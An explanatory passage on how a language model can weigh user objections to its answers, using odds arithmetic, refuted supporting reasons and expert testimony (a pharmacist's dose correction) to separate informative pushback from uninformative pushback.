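A user who writes "I think you're wrong" has not shown that any of the model's reasons is false. The objection is still evidence against the answer if this user objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose the model thinks its answer has a 0.9 probability of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, and the user objects to 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The objection halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.82. The model should be a little less confident but keep its answer. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question carries no information and the probability should stay at 0.9.

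When a user shows that one of a model's reasons is false, the model should stop relying on it. Suppose the model has recommended that Karen study music because of her report, and she uploads a letter from the school explaining the mix-up. The model should now judge her aptitude from her grades. How far its confidence should fall depends on how much the report contributed to it. If the report contributed nothing, the model has no reason to change its answer, even if the letter proves the report wrong.

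Many users fall between these two cases, because they say a reason is false without showing that it is. How the model should respond then depends on whether the user has authority over the facts. In Park and colleagues' puzzles, the user had set the facts and could withdraw them by saying so. But a user who says a published study was invented is making a new claim, which the model should weigh like any other testimony.

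An objection given without reasons can sometimes justify a larger change in belief than proof that one of the reasons for the belief was false. A pharmacist who tells a model only that its dose is wrong has not refuted any of the model's reasons, but she may well know the correct dose. If someone instead proves that one of five studies supporting the dose was invented, the other four may still be enough to justify it.
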